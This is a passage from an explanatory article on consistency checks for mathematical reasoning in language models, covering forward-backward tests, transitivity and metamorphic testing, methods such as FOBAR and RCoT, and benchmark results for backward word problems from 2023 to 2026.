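# Consistency checks for mathematical reasoning in language models: forward-backward and transitivity tests

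## What a consistency check is and what it is supposed to reveal

In a consistency check, researchers ask a language model several related questions and test whether its answers satisfy a logical relation that must hold among the true answers. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage piece by piece; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Given a mathematical problem, most current models write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, and then a final answer. Graders normally compare the final answer with the correct one, called the ground truth. When nobody knows the ground truth, a consistency check is one of the few alternatives. Researchers also run these checks on problems with known answers, to find out whether a model that gives the right answer has worked it out.

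### A right answer from a wrong method

A model can get the right answer to a problem without working it out. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) prints a model's solution to the following problem. Each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2, then reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds, the point is at (−7, −1). Where did it start?

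The model was small, and the researchers had trained it only by rewarding correct final answers. It tried to undo the process six times, but it counted each reflection or shift as a whole round. It therefore undid only six steps, or two rounds, and stopped at (−7, −1).

That is the correct answer. One round sends (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), so two rounds bring any point back to where it was, and undoing two rounds gives the same result as undoing six. The model's reasoning did not use this fact. With five rounds instead of six, the same method gives (−7, 1), but the true starting point is (7, 3).

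Accuracy is the share of final answers that match the key, so a correct answer counts the same whether the reasoning behind it was sound or faulty. Someone has to read the reasoning to tell the difference. Mang and colleagues read it for 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through faulty steps. When they gave the same questions to leading 2025 models, the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning ranged from 4 of 29 for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 12 of 25 for its smaller o4-mini. They had chosen the questions for being tricky, so these rates are not typical. Recall may be part of the explanation. When the researchers made the small model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. A model that already ranks the correct answer this highly can give it despite a faulty derivation,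 though the evidence that memorization is the cause is only correlational.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent audit of 3,528 solutions by eleven models to contest and expert-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers that earned credit came from guessing a formula and fitting it, extrapolating from a few cases, or searching for a number that fits, which the researchers call solution hacking. On textbook problems, only 2.2% of solutions were of this sort. The automatic judge used to produce these figures missed 39% of the cases that human experts had flagged, so the researchers treat the figures as lower bounds.

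Their category also includes some valid solutions. In one example, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until a product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the problem was meant to exercise number theory. But a whole number has only one factorization into primes, so the match proves the answer, even though the method is crude. The audit therefore counts departures from the expected method as well as broken reasoning. As an estimate of broken reasoning alone, it could as easily be too high as too low.

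The problem seems to be getting smaller, though unevenly. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the gap between right answers and faithful reasoning shrinks for the best and largest models. Ren and colleagues found the same decline across successive GPT and Gemini versions. In the Claude Opus line, however, the rate fell to 20.4% and then rose to 35.2% with the next version.

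### If P holds of the questions, Q must hold of the answers

Reading every chain of thought is slow, and it takes an expert or a second model that makes mistakes of its own. A consistency check needs only the final answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave the general form. Take questions x₁, …, xₙ whose true answers are y₁, …, yₙ, known or not. A consistency rule pairs a relation P among questions with a relation Q among answers, such that

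P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

Let f(x) be the model's answer to question x. The tester picks questions x₁, …, xₙ that satisfy P and checks whether the answers f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) satisfy Q. The correct answers satisfy Q, so if the model's answers do not, at least one of them is wrong, though the check does not show which.

Their example is a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. It must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, since no team can win the tournament without doing so. The check is appealing because a person can apply it without knowing anything about football. They need to understand how the two answers are related, but they don't need to be able to judge either one.

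Wrong answers can pass a consistency check. Suppose a model is asked separately whether 4,314 is divisible by 6 and whether it is divisible by 3. Every multiple of 6 is a multiple of 3, so "yes" followed by "no" fails the check, and at least one of those answers must be false. The other three combinations pass, but only "yes" to both is correct, since 4,314 is 6 × 719. "No" followed by "yes" passes with one wrong answer, and "no" to both passes with two.

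In software testing, a test is sound if every alarm it raises is a real error, and complete if every error raises an alarm. Fluri and colleagues chose rules that hold without exception, which makes their tests sound but not complete. The soundness depends on the rule being valid for the questions it is applied to. For example, they used OpenAI's GPT-4, one of the models under test, to reword forecasting questions, and then had to remove by hand the rewordings that had changed the meaning, because two different questions may properly get different answers. The tests can't be complete because wrong answers can be consistent with each other in many ways, and a finite set of rules excludes only some of them. A violation of a valid rule therefore proves an error, but passing the test doesn't prove that any individual answer is correct.

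A pass proves even less about the method. Suppose someone had checked the model's solution to the point problem by running the process forward from its answer. Six rounds from (−7, −1) end at (−7, −1), as the problem requires, so the check passes. In the five-round version, the same faulty method gives (−7, 1), but five rounds from there end at (7, 1), so the check fails. The method is equally faulty in both versions, so whether the check catches it depends on which instance the tester picks.

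### Correctness, rewording, linked questions and voting

People use "consistency" to mean several largely unrelated things, and much confusion in the literature comes from treating them as the same. Take the question "What is 17 × 24?"

Correctness is a match with the ground truth, here 408. It concerns one answer at a time, and someone has to have the key.

Agreement across rewordings means that the model gives the same answer when the same question is worded differently, for example when 17 × 24 is posed as the number of eggs in 17 boxes of 24. In the terms of Fluri and colleagues, this is the simplest rule, where P is sameness of meaning and Q is sameness of answer. A model that replies 398 every time has perfect agreement, although the correct answer is 408. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, sort each pair of equivalent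 questions by whether the model gets both right, both wrong, or exactly one right. On a simple ordering task, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on one wording and 72.0% on the other, but it was right on only one wording in 32.9% of pairs. It was right on both in 54.6% and wrong on both in 12.6%. The two averages were close because the changes in each direction nearly canceled out.

A check for agreement across logically linked questions compares answers to questions that differ in content. For example, a model can be asked for 17 × 24 and then for that result divided by 17, which has to be 24. A model that always answers 398 to the first question fails this check if it divides correctly, since 398 ÷ 17 is about 23.4. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a survey by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), gives an example from outside arithmetic, in which a question-answering model called Macaw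 affirmed that a magpie is a bird and that birds have wings, but denied that a magpie has wings. Forward-backward tests and transitivity tests both use linked questions.

Linked questions may be harder to answer consistently than reworded ones. In the forecasting experiments of Fluri and colleagues, GPT-4's answers were strongly inconsistent, by the study's threshold, on 12.5% of reworded questions and on 58.8% of question sets linked by Bayes' rule, which relates the probabilities of two events to the probability of each given the other. These rates are only loosely comparable because the score for Bayes' rule is a square root, so a discrepancy of 0.04 between the two sides of the rule counts as strong, whereas the probabilities given for two rewordings have to differ by 0.2.

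Majority voting chooses an answer but does not test it. The user samples the model N times on one question and keeps the most common answer. This relies on sound lines of reasoning tending to reach the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones. If a mistake produces the most common answer, the vote returns that answer. Voting also does not ensure that the reasoning behind the chosen answer is sound. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried weighting each vote by a quality score, as well as other ways of selecting among many samples. However many samples they drew, a gap remained between answers that matched the key and those that human readers also found soundly reasoned.

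Papers use "self-consistency" in different ways. Wang and colleagues, like most of the literature, use it for majority voting, a label that goes back to a 2022 paper on the technique. Cheng and colleagues note that the word is also used for a model that does not contradict itself across different questions. Fluri and colleagues call a model "self-inconsistent" when repeated runs of a single question give conflicting answers. A high "self-consistency" score may therefore mean any of three things, and readers can tell which only from the description of the experiment.

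### Older relatives

Consistency checks are older than language models. Schoolchildren use one when they check a subtraction by addition, which requires no answer key. If they calculate 503 − 268 as 235, then 235 + 268 should equal 503.

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) developed a theory of such checks for computer programs. Its program checker is a fast randomized procedure that may query an untrusted program. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) formally states the checker's two guarantees. If the program is right on all inputs, the checker outputs the correct answer with high probability. If the program is wrong on the input at hand, the checker outputs either "fail" or the correct answer, again with high probability. The second guarantee must hold for every possible faulty program and requires a separate proof for each type of problem.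 The consistency checks that researchers run on language models have no such proof, so although a failed check indicates an error somewhere, a passed check gives no comparable assurance that the answer is correct.

Metamorphic testing is more closely related, and Fluri and colleagues describe their approach as an instance of it. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) objected that testers discard test cases the program gets right. They proposed building new test cases from these successes, on the working assumption that the program still has a bug. One of their examples is a program that looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part still to search, but mistakenly skips one entry each time it moves to the upper half. When the tester searches for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the program correctly returns position 6. The tester then searches for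 the neighbors, 18 and 40, which must be at positions 5 and 7, and the program finds neither.

It is hard to tell whether a program has found the shortest route in a network. Chen and colleagues suggest also asking the program for the route in the opposite direction, which must have the same length if the roads are two-way. A faulty program will "most likely" give a different length the second time, because it will probably go wrong in a different place, but a program that made the same mistake in both directions would pass.

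### Genuine computation as a claim about a family

The list-searching program and the model with the reflected point each got one case right by a procedure that fails on nearby cases. From here on, genuine computation means reaching answers by a procedure that is valid for every problem of the kind, rather than by cues that work on familiar cases. The procedure need not be elegant or standard, so the search for six primes qualifies, but undoing two rounds in place of six does not because it fails at five.

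The claim that a model genuinely computes, in this sense, covers a whole family of problems, so no single answer can establish it. Jiang and Zhai base their tests on the same idea. They take a claim of competence to cover all the problems that one rule governs, including larger ones and equivalent formulations. They generate such problems with a program, so that they know the answers, and require the model to answer every version of every instance correctly. Because the family is infinite, a finite experiment can find failures but cannot show that the model would succeed beyond the cases tested.

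The definition concerns the procedure, so it allows for occasional slips in execution. A person who understands long multiplication still drops a digit now and then. But testers see only the answers, so they have to infer from them whether the procedure is valid. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this limit in their own results, which expose failures without locating the cause inside the model.

### Checking answers that nobody can grade

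Consistency checks matter most to people who have to supervise models on questions without an answer key. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of overseeing a system when the ground truth is hard or impossible to obtain, for instance because the system is better at the task than its overseers. Most proposals have humans and models work together toward answers that people can trust. Fluri and colleagues instead look for answers that people can be sure are wrong, and they found some even in a chess engine that plays far above human level. The checks are easy to run because the overseer needs only a rule and a second question. But passing them doesn't show that a model's answers are correct, and Fluri and colleagues warn against trusting a future model absolutely just because it passes simple checks.

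A stronger test now exists for some mathematical questions. If a model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can verify every step and reject flawed reasoning even when the conclusion is correct. A proof that passes establishes the formal statement, however the model produced it. But someone has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original question, and Wang and colleagues (2025) called that translation a significant challenge. Many answers also come without a formal proof, including most answers to word problems and everyday calculations. Even when there is a proof, it establishes only one result and does not show whether the model's method will work on the next problem of the same kind.

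## Running a problem backward: recovering a hidden number from the answer

Checking a subtraction by addition works because addition reverses subtraction. The same idea extends to word problems by hiding one number in the question, supplying the answer, and asking for the hidden number.

*Fill in the Blank* (Deb, Oza and colleagues, 2023) defines a forward problem as a question and its answer A. The backward problem replaces one numerical quantity in the question with a blank, which gives Q, and presents the pair (Q, A). The solver has to find the missing number. In one example, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, except that every second glass costs only 60% of that price. The forward answer is 8 × 5 + 8 × 3 = $64. The backward problem leaves out the 60 and gives the answer as 64. The eight full-price glasses cost $40, so the other eight cost $24, or $3 each, which is 60% of $5.

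Researchers use such problems in two ways. To measure how well a model works backward, they give it the correct answer, which requires an answer key, and count how often it recovers the hidden number. To check the model's own answer, they supply that answer instead. This second use is a forward-backward test, and it needs no answer key because researchers already know the hidden number from the original question. If the model does not recover that number, it made a mistake in at least one direction.

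A solver can work either forward or backward to solve a backward problem. *Select and Improve* (2026) gives a small example in arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 10. The original uses code names for the digits, but in ordinary numbers, someone adds 3 to an unknown number, then adds 1, and gets 3. The solver can write the steps in their given order, x + 3 + 1 = 3, and solve for x, or start from the result and undo the steps by subtracting 1 and then 3. Both methods give 10.

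Conversely, backward steps can help with a forward problem. In *Reason from Future*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had models alternate between working back from the goal to find which quantity they needed next and calculating toward the goal. In one example, Jon finishes a triathlon in 170 minutes, 10 minutes ahead of James. The model answered 160 minutes for James's time with ordinary prompts and the correct 180 with the alternating method. This method is for solving ordinary problems and does not compare a forward result with a backward one.

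### When the answer fixes the hidden number

Let h be the hidden number, and let g(h) be the correct answer to the question when that number is h and everything else stays the same. The answer determines h only if g is one-to-one over the values that the question allows:

if g(h) = g(h′), then h = h′.

For Kylar's glasses, g(h) = 40 + 0.4h, where h is the percentage, so each total price comes from exactly one percentage.

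When a problem rounds its answer, more than one hidden number can fit. Suppose 130 pupils travel in buses that hold 40 each. Since 130 ÷ 40 = 3.25, they need 4 buses. If the tester hides the 130 and supplies the 4, any number of pupils from 121 to 160 is correct, but a grader who expects 130 would wrongly reject a reply of 150. Hiding the capacity instead causes the same problem, since any whole number of seats from 33 to 43 also gives 4 buses.

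The condition fails completely when the solution does not use the hidden number. One of the sample questions that Deb and colleagues print from their own data has this flaw. A bus carries 28 children. At a stop, 82 children get on and some get off, after which 30 are on board. How many more got on than got off? The answer is 30 − 28 = 2, which does not depend on the 82. If the 82 is hidden, any number from 2 upward fits.

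That question comes from SVAMP, one of three benchmarks they converted. In another, GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, they checked 50 backward questions that their strongest method had answered wrongly and found none with an undetermined blank. Unanswerable questions would tend to be among the failures, so this is good evidence that undetermined blanks are rare in GSM8K, but it does not apply to SVAMP.

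They found the opposite flaw in 10 of the 50, where a reader could fill the blank without looking at the answer. In one, Carla dresses three quarters of her octuplets in purple and ____ in blue. Filling such a blank correctly does not show that a model can reason from an answer to a missing condition.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReverseMath*, screened for both faults. They had Google's Gemini-3-Flash rewrite each problem as a natural-sounding question about the hidden number. The same model then tried to solve the rewritten problem and checked whether it had several possible answers or gave the number away. The researchers kept a problem only if the model's solution matched the hidden number. One rejected problem was to count the ways 7 people can sit around a table if no two of 3 named people may be neighbors. Readers could still work out the hidden 3 by counting the names in the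 problem.

The screening succeeded for at least 93% of the problems in every benchmark. But if one hidden number failed, the program tried another, so the screening probably favored numbers that are easy to recover.

### Division is easy, factoring is hard

Even when only one number fits, finding it can take more or less work than the forward problem. If the 97 is missing from 89 × 97 = 8,633, the solver can divide 8,633 by 89. If both factors are missing, the solver has to factor 8,633, and someone who tries the primes in order will fail 23 times before reaching 89. A computer can multiply and divide numbers hundreds of digits long almost instantly, but nobody has published a fast general method for factoring them on an ordinary computer.

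*Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) likens forward problems to multiplication and inverse problems to factoring. It describes an artificial task in which the experimenter can set the imbalance between the two directions. Each input has one output, but each output has K possible inputs. If those K inputs are equally likely, the uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 0 for the output given the input and ln K for the input given the output. No solver can then name the original input more than once in K attempts on average. In the bus problem K is 40, so even a perfect reasoner would match the expected 130 only 2.5% of the time.

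Factoring 8,633 is hard for a different reason. It has only one pair of factors above 1, so no information is missing, and the difficulty is entirely in finding them. A low backward score can result from missing information or from a hard search, but only missing information makes the question unfair.

Most backward tests hide a single number, which rules out factoring. Deb and colleagues hid only one because with two or more blanks they would first have had to check that a unique solution exists. Even with one blank, the backward problem can require a different skill from the forward one. Finding what $1,000 becomes after ten years at 3% interest takes repeated multiplication by 1.03, but recovering the 3% from the final sum takes a tenth root.

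### Choosing among answers by working backward

Backward problems can be used to choose among the answers a model gives when it tries the same question many times. Weng and colleagues published such a method, Self-Verification, in 2022. According to *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023), the method takes the two most common answers and has the model rewrite the question and each answer as a statement. It then hides a number in the statement, asks the model to recover it, and selects the answer that better leads back to that number.

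The rewriting can introduce mistakes, so Jiang and colleagues dropped it in their own method, FOBAR (forward-backward reasoning). FOBAR replaces one number in the question with x, leaves the rest unchanged, and adds a fixed sentence that gives a candidate answer and asks for x. Other methods have the model rebuild the whole question.

FOBAR starts with a majority vote. The model answers the question M times, and each distinct answer a receives a forward score equal to its share of the votes:

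P_F(a) = (number of attempts that gave a) ÷ M.

Next, the program hides each number in the question in turn. For every candidate answer and every hidden number, the model makes several attempts at recovery, eight in the main experiments. Let Z(a) be the total number of successful recoveries when the supplied answer is a. The backward score is that candidate's share of all successes:

P_B(a) = (Z(a) + ε) ÷ (Σ Z(a′) + kε),

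where the sum runs over all k candidates and ε = 10⁻⁸ prevents division by zero. The final score is proportional to

P_F(a)^α × P_B(a)^(1 − α).

With α = 1 this is plain majority voting, and with α = 0 only the backward attempts count. Jiang and colleagues set α to ½, which gives the geometric mean, so a candidate with a score near zero in either direction has little chance of winning.

In FOBAR's worked example, the problem is to find the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. The correct answer is 21 (21 + 23 + 25 = 69). In 40 attempts, the model answered 21 sixteen times and 23 twenty-four times, so a majority vote selects 23. For the backward step, the program hid the 69 in the problem and supplied a candidate answer. Given 21, the model recovered 69 in all ten attempts. Given 23, it produced 75 (23 + 25 + 27) in all ten. The answer 21 therefore has a forward score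 of 0.4 and a backward score of almost 1, with a geometric mean of about 0.63. The answer 23 has scores of 0.6 and about 10⁻⁹, with a geometric mean of about 0.00002, so FOBAR selects 21.

The wrong answer probably came from calculating 69 ÷ 3 = 23, which gives the middle of the three numbers. The backward attempts exposed the mistake because they treated 23 as the smallest number, as the question requires. If the model had confused the smallest number with the middle one again, it would have calculated 3 × 23 = 69, and the wrong answer would have passed the check.

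More generally, suppose h is the hidden number and g(h) is the correct answer, but the model's forward method calculates f(h) and its backward method calculates b. The test checks whether b(f(h)) = h. If b is the inverse of g, only a correct answer passes, but if b is the inverse of f, every answer passes, even when f is wrong.

FOBAR helps some models more than others. Jiang and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on six sets of mathematical problems. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers with a standard chain-of-thought prompt.

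| Model | Majority voting | Self-Verification | Backward score only | FOBAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 81.4 | 75.8 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 85.5 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 91.4 |

FOBAR beat simple voting by 2.1 points with the weakest model and by 0.3 with the strongest. A second style of prompt produced similar gains, from 1.8 points down to 0.3. The researchers ran each experiment once because of the cost, so the smallest differences may be noise. Their implementation of Self-Verification did worse than simple voting with all three models.

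FOBAR also needs more computation. For a question with three numbers and two candidate answers, it adds 48 backward attempts to GPT-4's ten forward ones. The comparison with voting gave both methods the same number of forward attempts, so FOBAR made more attempts in total. Even with more attempts, voting might not have matched FOBAR, because voting's accuracy leveled off as the number of attempts grew.

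With GPT-3.5-Turbo and the second prompt, voting failed on 505 questions. In 211 of these, the model never produced the correct answer, so no method of choosing among its answers could have helped. FOBAR cut the other 294 failures to 240. The backward check is rather weak because wrong candidates also passed it fairly often. Averaged over the six sets, correct candidates led to the hidden number about twice as often as wrong ones.

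### The drop of 2023 and the wording of the question

Deb and colleagues studied backward problems as a task in its own right. They converted three sets of grade-school word problems, GSM8K, SVAMP and MultiArith, with a program that blanked out the second number in each question, counting words such as "half" and "twice" as numbers. This gave 1,272 backward problems from GSM8K, 1,000 from SVAMP and 600 from MultiArith. Each prompt began with eight worked examples in the same format as the question. Scores are percentages of correct answers, written as forward → backward.

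| Benchmark | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | PaLM-2 (Google) | LLaMA-2-70B (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.8 → 38.6 | 58.4 → 10.8 | 60.5 → 15.2 | 37.0 → 6.8 |
| SVAMP | 90.5 → 43.9 | 79.1 → 20.4 | 73.7 → 11.2 | 70.3 → 20.3 |
| MultiArith | 97.8 → 54.8 | 97.0 → 14.5 | 95.7 → 6.3 | 89.2 → 11.0 |

GPT-4 solved 92.8% of the forward problems in GSM8K and 38.6% of the backward ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo's drop on MultiArith, from 97.0% to 14.5%, is more surprising because the problems are so easy. In a typical backward problem, Lana picks 36 tulips and an unknown number of roses, uses 70 flowers, and has 3 left over.

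Much of the drop depended on wording. In the original format, the backward problem kept its forward question. In one example, a grove has 15 trees, workers will plant a blank number of trees, and the question is how many trees there will be afterward. The answer, 21, followed on a separate line. The model had to infer from the examples that its task was to fill in the blank rather than answer the question.

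Deb and colleagues then had GPT-3.5-Turbo restate each problem with x as the hidden number before solving it. For example, workers plant x trees, there are then 21 trees, and the model must find x. Restating problems this way raised its backward accuracy from 10.8% to 36.1% on GSM8K and from 14.5% to 71.7% on MultiArith. Restating them in ordinary words, without an x, raised GSM8K accuracy only to just under 20%.

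The algebraic wording closed more than half of the gap between the backward score and the forward score of 58.4% on GSM8K. This gain may not come purely from the format, because naming the unknown and stating the old answer as a fact is also the first step of an algebraic solution, so the rewording may have supplied some of the reasoning. GPT-4 was not tested with this wording, so how much of its drop came from wording is unknown. Forward scores also vary. Jiang and colleagues measured 77.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo on forward GSM8K problems, almost 19 points higher.

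In another variant, GPT-3.5-Turbo restated the problem and wrote its equations as a program for separate software to solve. Accuracy reached 48.7%, within 10 points of the forward score, which the model achieved without this help. Such software works equally well whichever quantity is unknown, so the improvement suggests that some of the backward failures came from rearranging equations rather than from misunderstanding the story.

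GPT-3.5-Turbo was better at checking a number in the blank than at finding one. When the researchers filled in the blank and asked the model whether the stated answer followed, it accepted 75.9% of the correct numbers and rejected 92.6% of the wrong ones. But the wrong numbers were 2 to 10 times too large, so the test does not show whether the model would reject wrong numbers closer to the correct one.

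In a side experiment, the researchers hid a whole phrase instead of a number. A football team plays 22 games, the hidden phrase says that it won 8 more than it lost, and the supplied answer is 15 wins. GPT-3.5-Turbo filled the gap with the statement that the team won 15 games, which makes the supplied answer true without the intended reasoning. With the basic prompt, the researchers accepted 22 of 100 completions as correct, but 14 of those 22 simply restated the answer. Hiding a single number prevents this, provided that only one number fits.

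*MetaMath* (2023) describes the same weakness in smaller models trained for mathematics, using 1,270 backward questions made from GSM8K. Its own model, whose training data included backward questions, did significantly better. High backward scores in later models may therefore partly reflect practice on such problems. Some later training methods also reward agreement between the forward and backward directions.

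### Scores from 2025 and 2026

A later test of GPT-4 gave a much smaller gap. In *CogMath*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models nine follow-up questions about each problem. One follow-up hid a number and supplied the answer, and another asked about an intermediate step. GPT-4 passed both on 83.2% of GSM8K problems, so its backward accuracy was at least 83.2%. Its forward accuracy was 95.4%, which makes the gap at most about 12 points, compared with 54 in Deb and colleagues' experiment.

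On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4's gap was at most 6 points. Gemini-1.5-Flash passed both follow-ups on 65.9% of the problems but solved only 61.5% of the originals, so it did better backward than forward. The wording had changed since 2023, and "GPT-4" names several successive versions, so it is impossible to say whether the wording or the model version made the difference. Liu and colleagues emphasize that recovering the hidden number was still one of the follow-ups models failed most often, even on problems they had solved forward.

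*ReverseMath* provides the best matched evidence because it pairs each backward problem with its forward original. Zhao and colleagues tested 20 models with downloadable weights, sampled ten replies to every problem, and averaged the share of correct answers. The table shows five models on four of the six benchmarks, again with the forward score first. AgentCoMa mixes arithmetic with common sense, and AIME is a difficult American school competition.

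| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AgentCoMa | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 52.1 → 41.4 | 29.7 → 31.6 | 15.2 → 14.2 | 0.4 → 11.1 |
| Gemma3-27B | 95.0 → 96.1 | 79.0 → 75.5 | 59.8 → 56.1 | 16.4 → 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.4 → 95.6 | 65.1 → 67.9 | 61.0 → 54.3 | 4.6 → 36.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 96.6 → 96.5 | 69.0 → 74.2 | 75.0 → 60.5 | 41.8 → 28.9 |
| Nemotron-32B | 93.2 → 89.0 | 54.4 → 47.8 | 71.3 → 43.8 | 20.0 → 13.6 |

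The models no longer show the general collapse in backward accuracy seen in 2023. On GSM8K, 15 of the 20 models did worse backward, but by 14.5 points at most, and the strongest models hardly changed. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, 12 models did better backward and 7 did worse. On AIME 2025, 14 models improved, some by very large margins. Zhao and colleagues partly attribute this to low starting scores and the small number of problems (28). Another possible reason is that the numbers stated in contest problems are often small, so a solver who knows the final answer can try possible values one by one.

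As with reworded questions, similar averages can hide large changes on individual problems. On MATH-500, the average score across all models was 51.7% forward and 53.9% backward. But a typical model got 13.5% of the problems right forward and wrong backward, so gains on other problems must have offset these losses. Models from the same family tended to fail backward on the same problems, which suggests that shared training data or methods play a part.

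Zhao and colleagues also looked for signs of memorization. When asked for the hidden number, a model sometimes gave the answer to the original problem instead. In one reply, it correctly derived −1, rejected that result because a length cannot be negative, and then reached the original answer, 20, by writing the false equation 100 − |−1| = 20. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model may have reverted to a memorized answer. But it could also have copied the answer from the question, because a backward problem states the original answer.

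Such replies are also rare, making up between 0.7% and 3.7%, depending on the benchmark, of the cases in which a model solved the forward problem but failed the backward one. Their frequency also depends on wording. When the researchers left the forward question in place and added a request for the hidden number, 5.7% of replies on GSM8K repeated the original answer, compared with 1.4% when the wording was natural.

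In *Constructing Reverse Thinking* (September 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues report scores for what they call backward subsets, but these have no forward counterparts. They selected 171 existing problems from GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME that they judged easier to solve by working from the goal, without hiding any numbers or reversing any questions. Comparing a subset with its full benchmark therefore means comparing different problems.

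Alibaba's Qwen3-14B scored lower on the subsets than on the full benchmarks, with 92.4% against 96.4% on GSM8K, 91.3% against 93.6% on MATH-500, and 58.3% against 66.7% on AIME. The selected problems may therefore be harder for any method, although GLM-Z1-9B did slightly better on the GSM8K subset (96.3%) than on the full benchmark (95.0%). All the AIME subset scores are multiples of one twelfth, which implies that the subset has only 12 problems and that a single answer moves a score by more than 8 points.

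The same researchers built a set of 300 new problems called BQ. A third of them swap known and unknown quantities, as a backward problem does. Another third ask which conditions would lead to a given intermediate result, and the rest ask the model to find an error in a solution. Qwen3-14B scored 90.3% on the whole set, and 93.0% after the researchers trained it on the same three types of problem. BQ has no matched forward scores either. The trained model labeled its own reasoning as backward on only 79% of BQ problems, although the set was built for backward reasoning.

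In this study, Qwen3-8B used an average of 5,743 tokens (word fragments) per reply on MATH-500 and 12,324 on AIME 2024. Zhao and colleagues had stopped replies in *ReverseMath* at 4,096 tokens on MATH-500 and 8,192 on AIME, which probably cut off many of the longer chains of thought. This casts doubt on some of the paper's matched scores, since a reasoning model's backward score could drop simply because the backward solution took longer to write.

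None of these studies reports matched scores for the strongest models of 2026. *Constructing Reverse Thinking* mentions that GPT-5 did better than small models on the selected problems but still failed some, without giving a figure. The evidence supports the limited claim that a large backward deficit is no longer typical of models released up to 2025 when the problem has one answer and the model is plainly asked for it.

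### What a gap between the two directions can mean

When a model scores lower backward than forward, it may have misread the task, the hidden number may not be unique, or the inverse may be harder. Researchers have to rule out all three before they can attribute the gap to the model's reasoning. Careful problem design can prevent the first two. The third is harder to rule out, because a well-worded backward problem is also an ordinary forward problem. Someone who hadn't seen the original question about Kylar's glasses would read the backward version as a normal percentage exercise. A fair comparison would therefore need ordinary problems that require the same operations. If a model fails to recover the discount but also fails other percentage problems of equal length, its difficulty is with percentages, not with running a problem backward.

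If a gap between forward and backward accuracy remains after all these controls, the model's skill with a relation depends on which quantity is unknown. That is evidence against the idea that the model represents the whole situation and reads off whatever the question asks for. It doesn't show that the forward answers came from shortcuts. A machine that can multiply but not divide computes every product by a valid method and still fails every backward problem. Whether those failures count against genuine computation depends on which problems the claim covers. They refute the claim that the machine can find any one of two factors and their product from the other two, but not the claim that it can multiply.

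The absence of a gap is just as ambiguous. A model may do well in both directions because it represents the relation between the quantities, or because its training included many problems of both types and it learned a separate routine for each. Equal averages also do not show that the model can solve the same problem in both directions. To test this, researchers have to score the two versions of each problem as a pair, as Jiang and Zhai did with reworded questions.

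## Other round trips: rebuilding the question, translating to formal language and back, reversing stored facts

"Backward" and "reverse" reasoning can also mean tasks without a hidden number, such as rebuilding a whole question from its solution, translating a statement into a formal language and back, recalling a memorized fact in the reverse direction, or searching for a proof starting from the conclusion. Models fail at these tasks for different reasons, so a weakness in one is poor evidence of a weakness in another.

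### Rebuilding the question from its solution

Mary has 2 potted plants on each of her 40 window ledges and has just received 18 more. If she gives away one plant from each ledge, how many will she have left? The answer is 18 + 80 − 40 = 58. A language model left out the 18 new plants and answered 80 − 40 = 40. When asked to write a problem that fit this solution, it left out the new plants again.

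The example comes from *RCoT* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which uses such differences to find mistakes. The model rebuilds the problem from its solution and breaks both versions into lists of conditions. It then checks whether each condition on one list follows from the other. If a condition appears only in the original, the model probably overlooked it when solving the problem, and if it appears only in the rebuilt version, the model probably invented it. The model also compares the question in each version. If it finds any difference, it receives a description of the difference and revises its solution. Otherwise, RCoT treats the solution as correct.

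With this method, ChatGPT's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 79.0% to 82.0%. Telling it only that a suspect answer was wrong, without listing the differences, gave 80.0%. The method needed the condition-by-condition comparison. When ChatGPT compared the two problems as wholes, accuracy fell to 74.2%, lower than without any checking.

The method finds misreadings but not miscalculations. Xue and colleagues sorted 100 of ChatGPT's wrong solutions by type of error. In 45 of them, the model had overlooked a condition, invented one or misunderstood the question, and the method found the cause in 26. It found none of the errors in the other 55, which included mistakes in calculation and logic. This is expected. If the model had included Mary's 18 new plants but miscalculated 98 − 40 as 68, the solution would still contain every condition, and the rebuilt problem would match the original.

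Kim and Yoon (2025), in *CCQA*, use rebuilt questions to choose among several solutions from small models. Each model solves a problem five times. If no answer gets at least three votes, a separate model writes a question from each solution, and the program selects the solution whose question is most similar to the original. The similarity score is

0.4 × BLEU + 0.6 × cosine similarity,

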